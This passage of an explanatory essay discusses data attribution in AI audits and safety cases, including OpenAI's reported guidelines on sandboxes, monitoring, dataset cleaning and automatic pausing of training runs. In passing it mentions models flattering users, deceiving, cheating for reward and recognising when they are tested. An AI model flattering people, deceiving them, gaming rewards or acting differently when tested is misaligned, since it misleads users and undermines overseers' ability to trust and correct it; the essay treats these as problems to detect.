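These scores are too low for attribution to replace traceability, but an audit requires less accuracy because a wrong lead wastes only a few minutes of reading. For an auditor who suspects that a model flatters its users, a ranked list of training examples is a better starting point than a random sample. Attribution can also point to sources that the developer didn't suspect or didn't mention, if the auditor can search all the data.

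Cheng and colleagues argue that outside access to attribution would make companies more accountable for how they collect data and how accurate their models are, but they expect these benefits to do little to reduce large-scale risks. They see more promise for attribution in technical safety research, where it could help identify which data leads to behavior such as deception. They put its potential there in the same category as that of research into the internal workings of models. They also warn that better attribution could speed up the development of more capable models, which might increase the risks.

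The main danger of relying on attribution is false reassurance. A report that traces a failure to 20 documents looks like an explanation, even if 1,000 others would have had the same effect. Finding no suspicious documents seems to show that the training data is safe, even if the method would have missed most of them. Auditors can reduce this danger by treating influence scores as leads. The scores would go into the record of the investigation, and the safety case would cite only the retraining and the tests that followed.

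### Safety cases in practice

Safety cases have a long history in other industries, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about using them for frontier AI as nascent. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and says OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. Because OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring while it trains and tests a model. In the terms used above, this is mostly a control argument.

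On 29 September, OpenAI set out guidelines for making training safer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Under the guidelines, developers should clean training datasets using AI agents and human reviewers, avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognize tests, and pause a run automatically when monitoring detects dangerous behavior.

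The newspaper's account doesn't mention attribution, and it is unclear whether OpenAI uses it anywhere in this process. Reviewing a dataset before training controls the input, like the filters in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

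One of OpenAI's guidelines recommends storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident. This would also make attribution easier, because these are among the records an investigator would need to trace a behavior learned by reinforcement.
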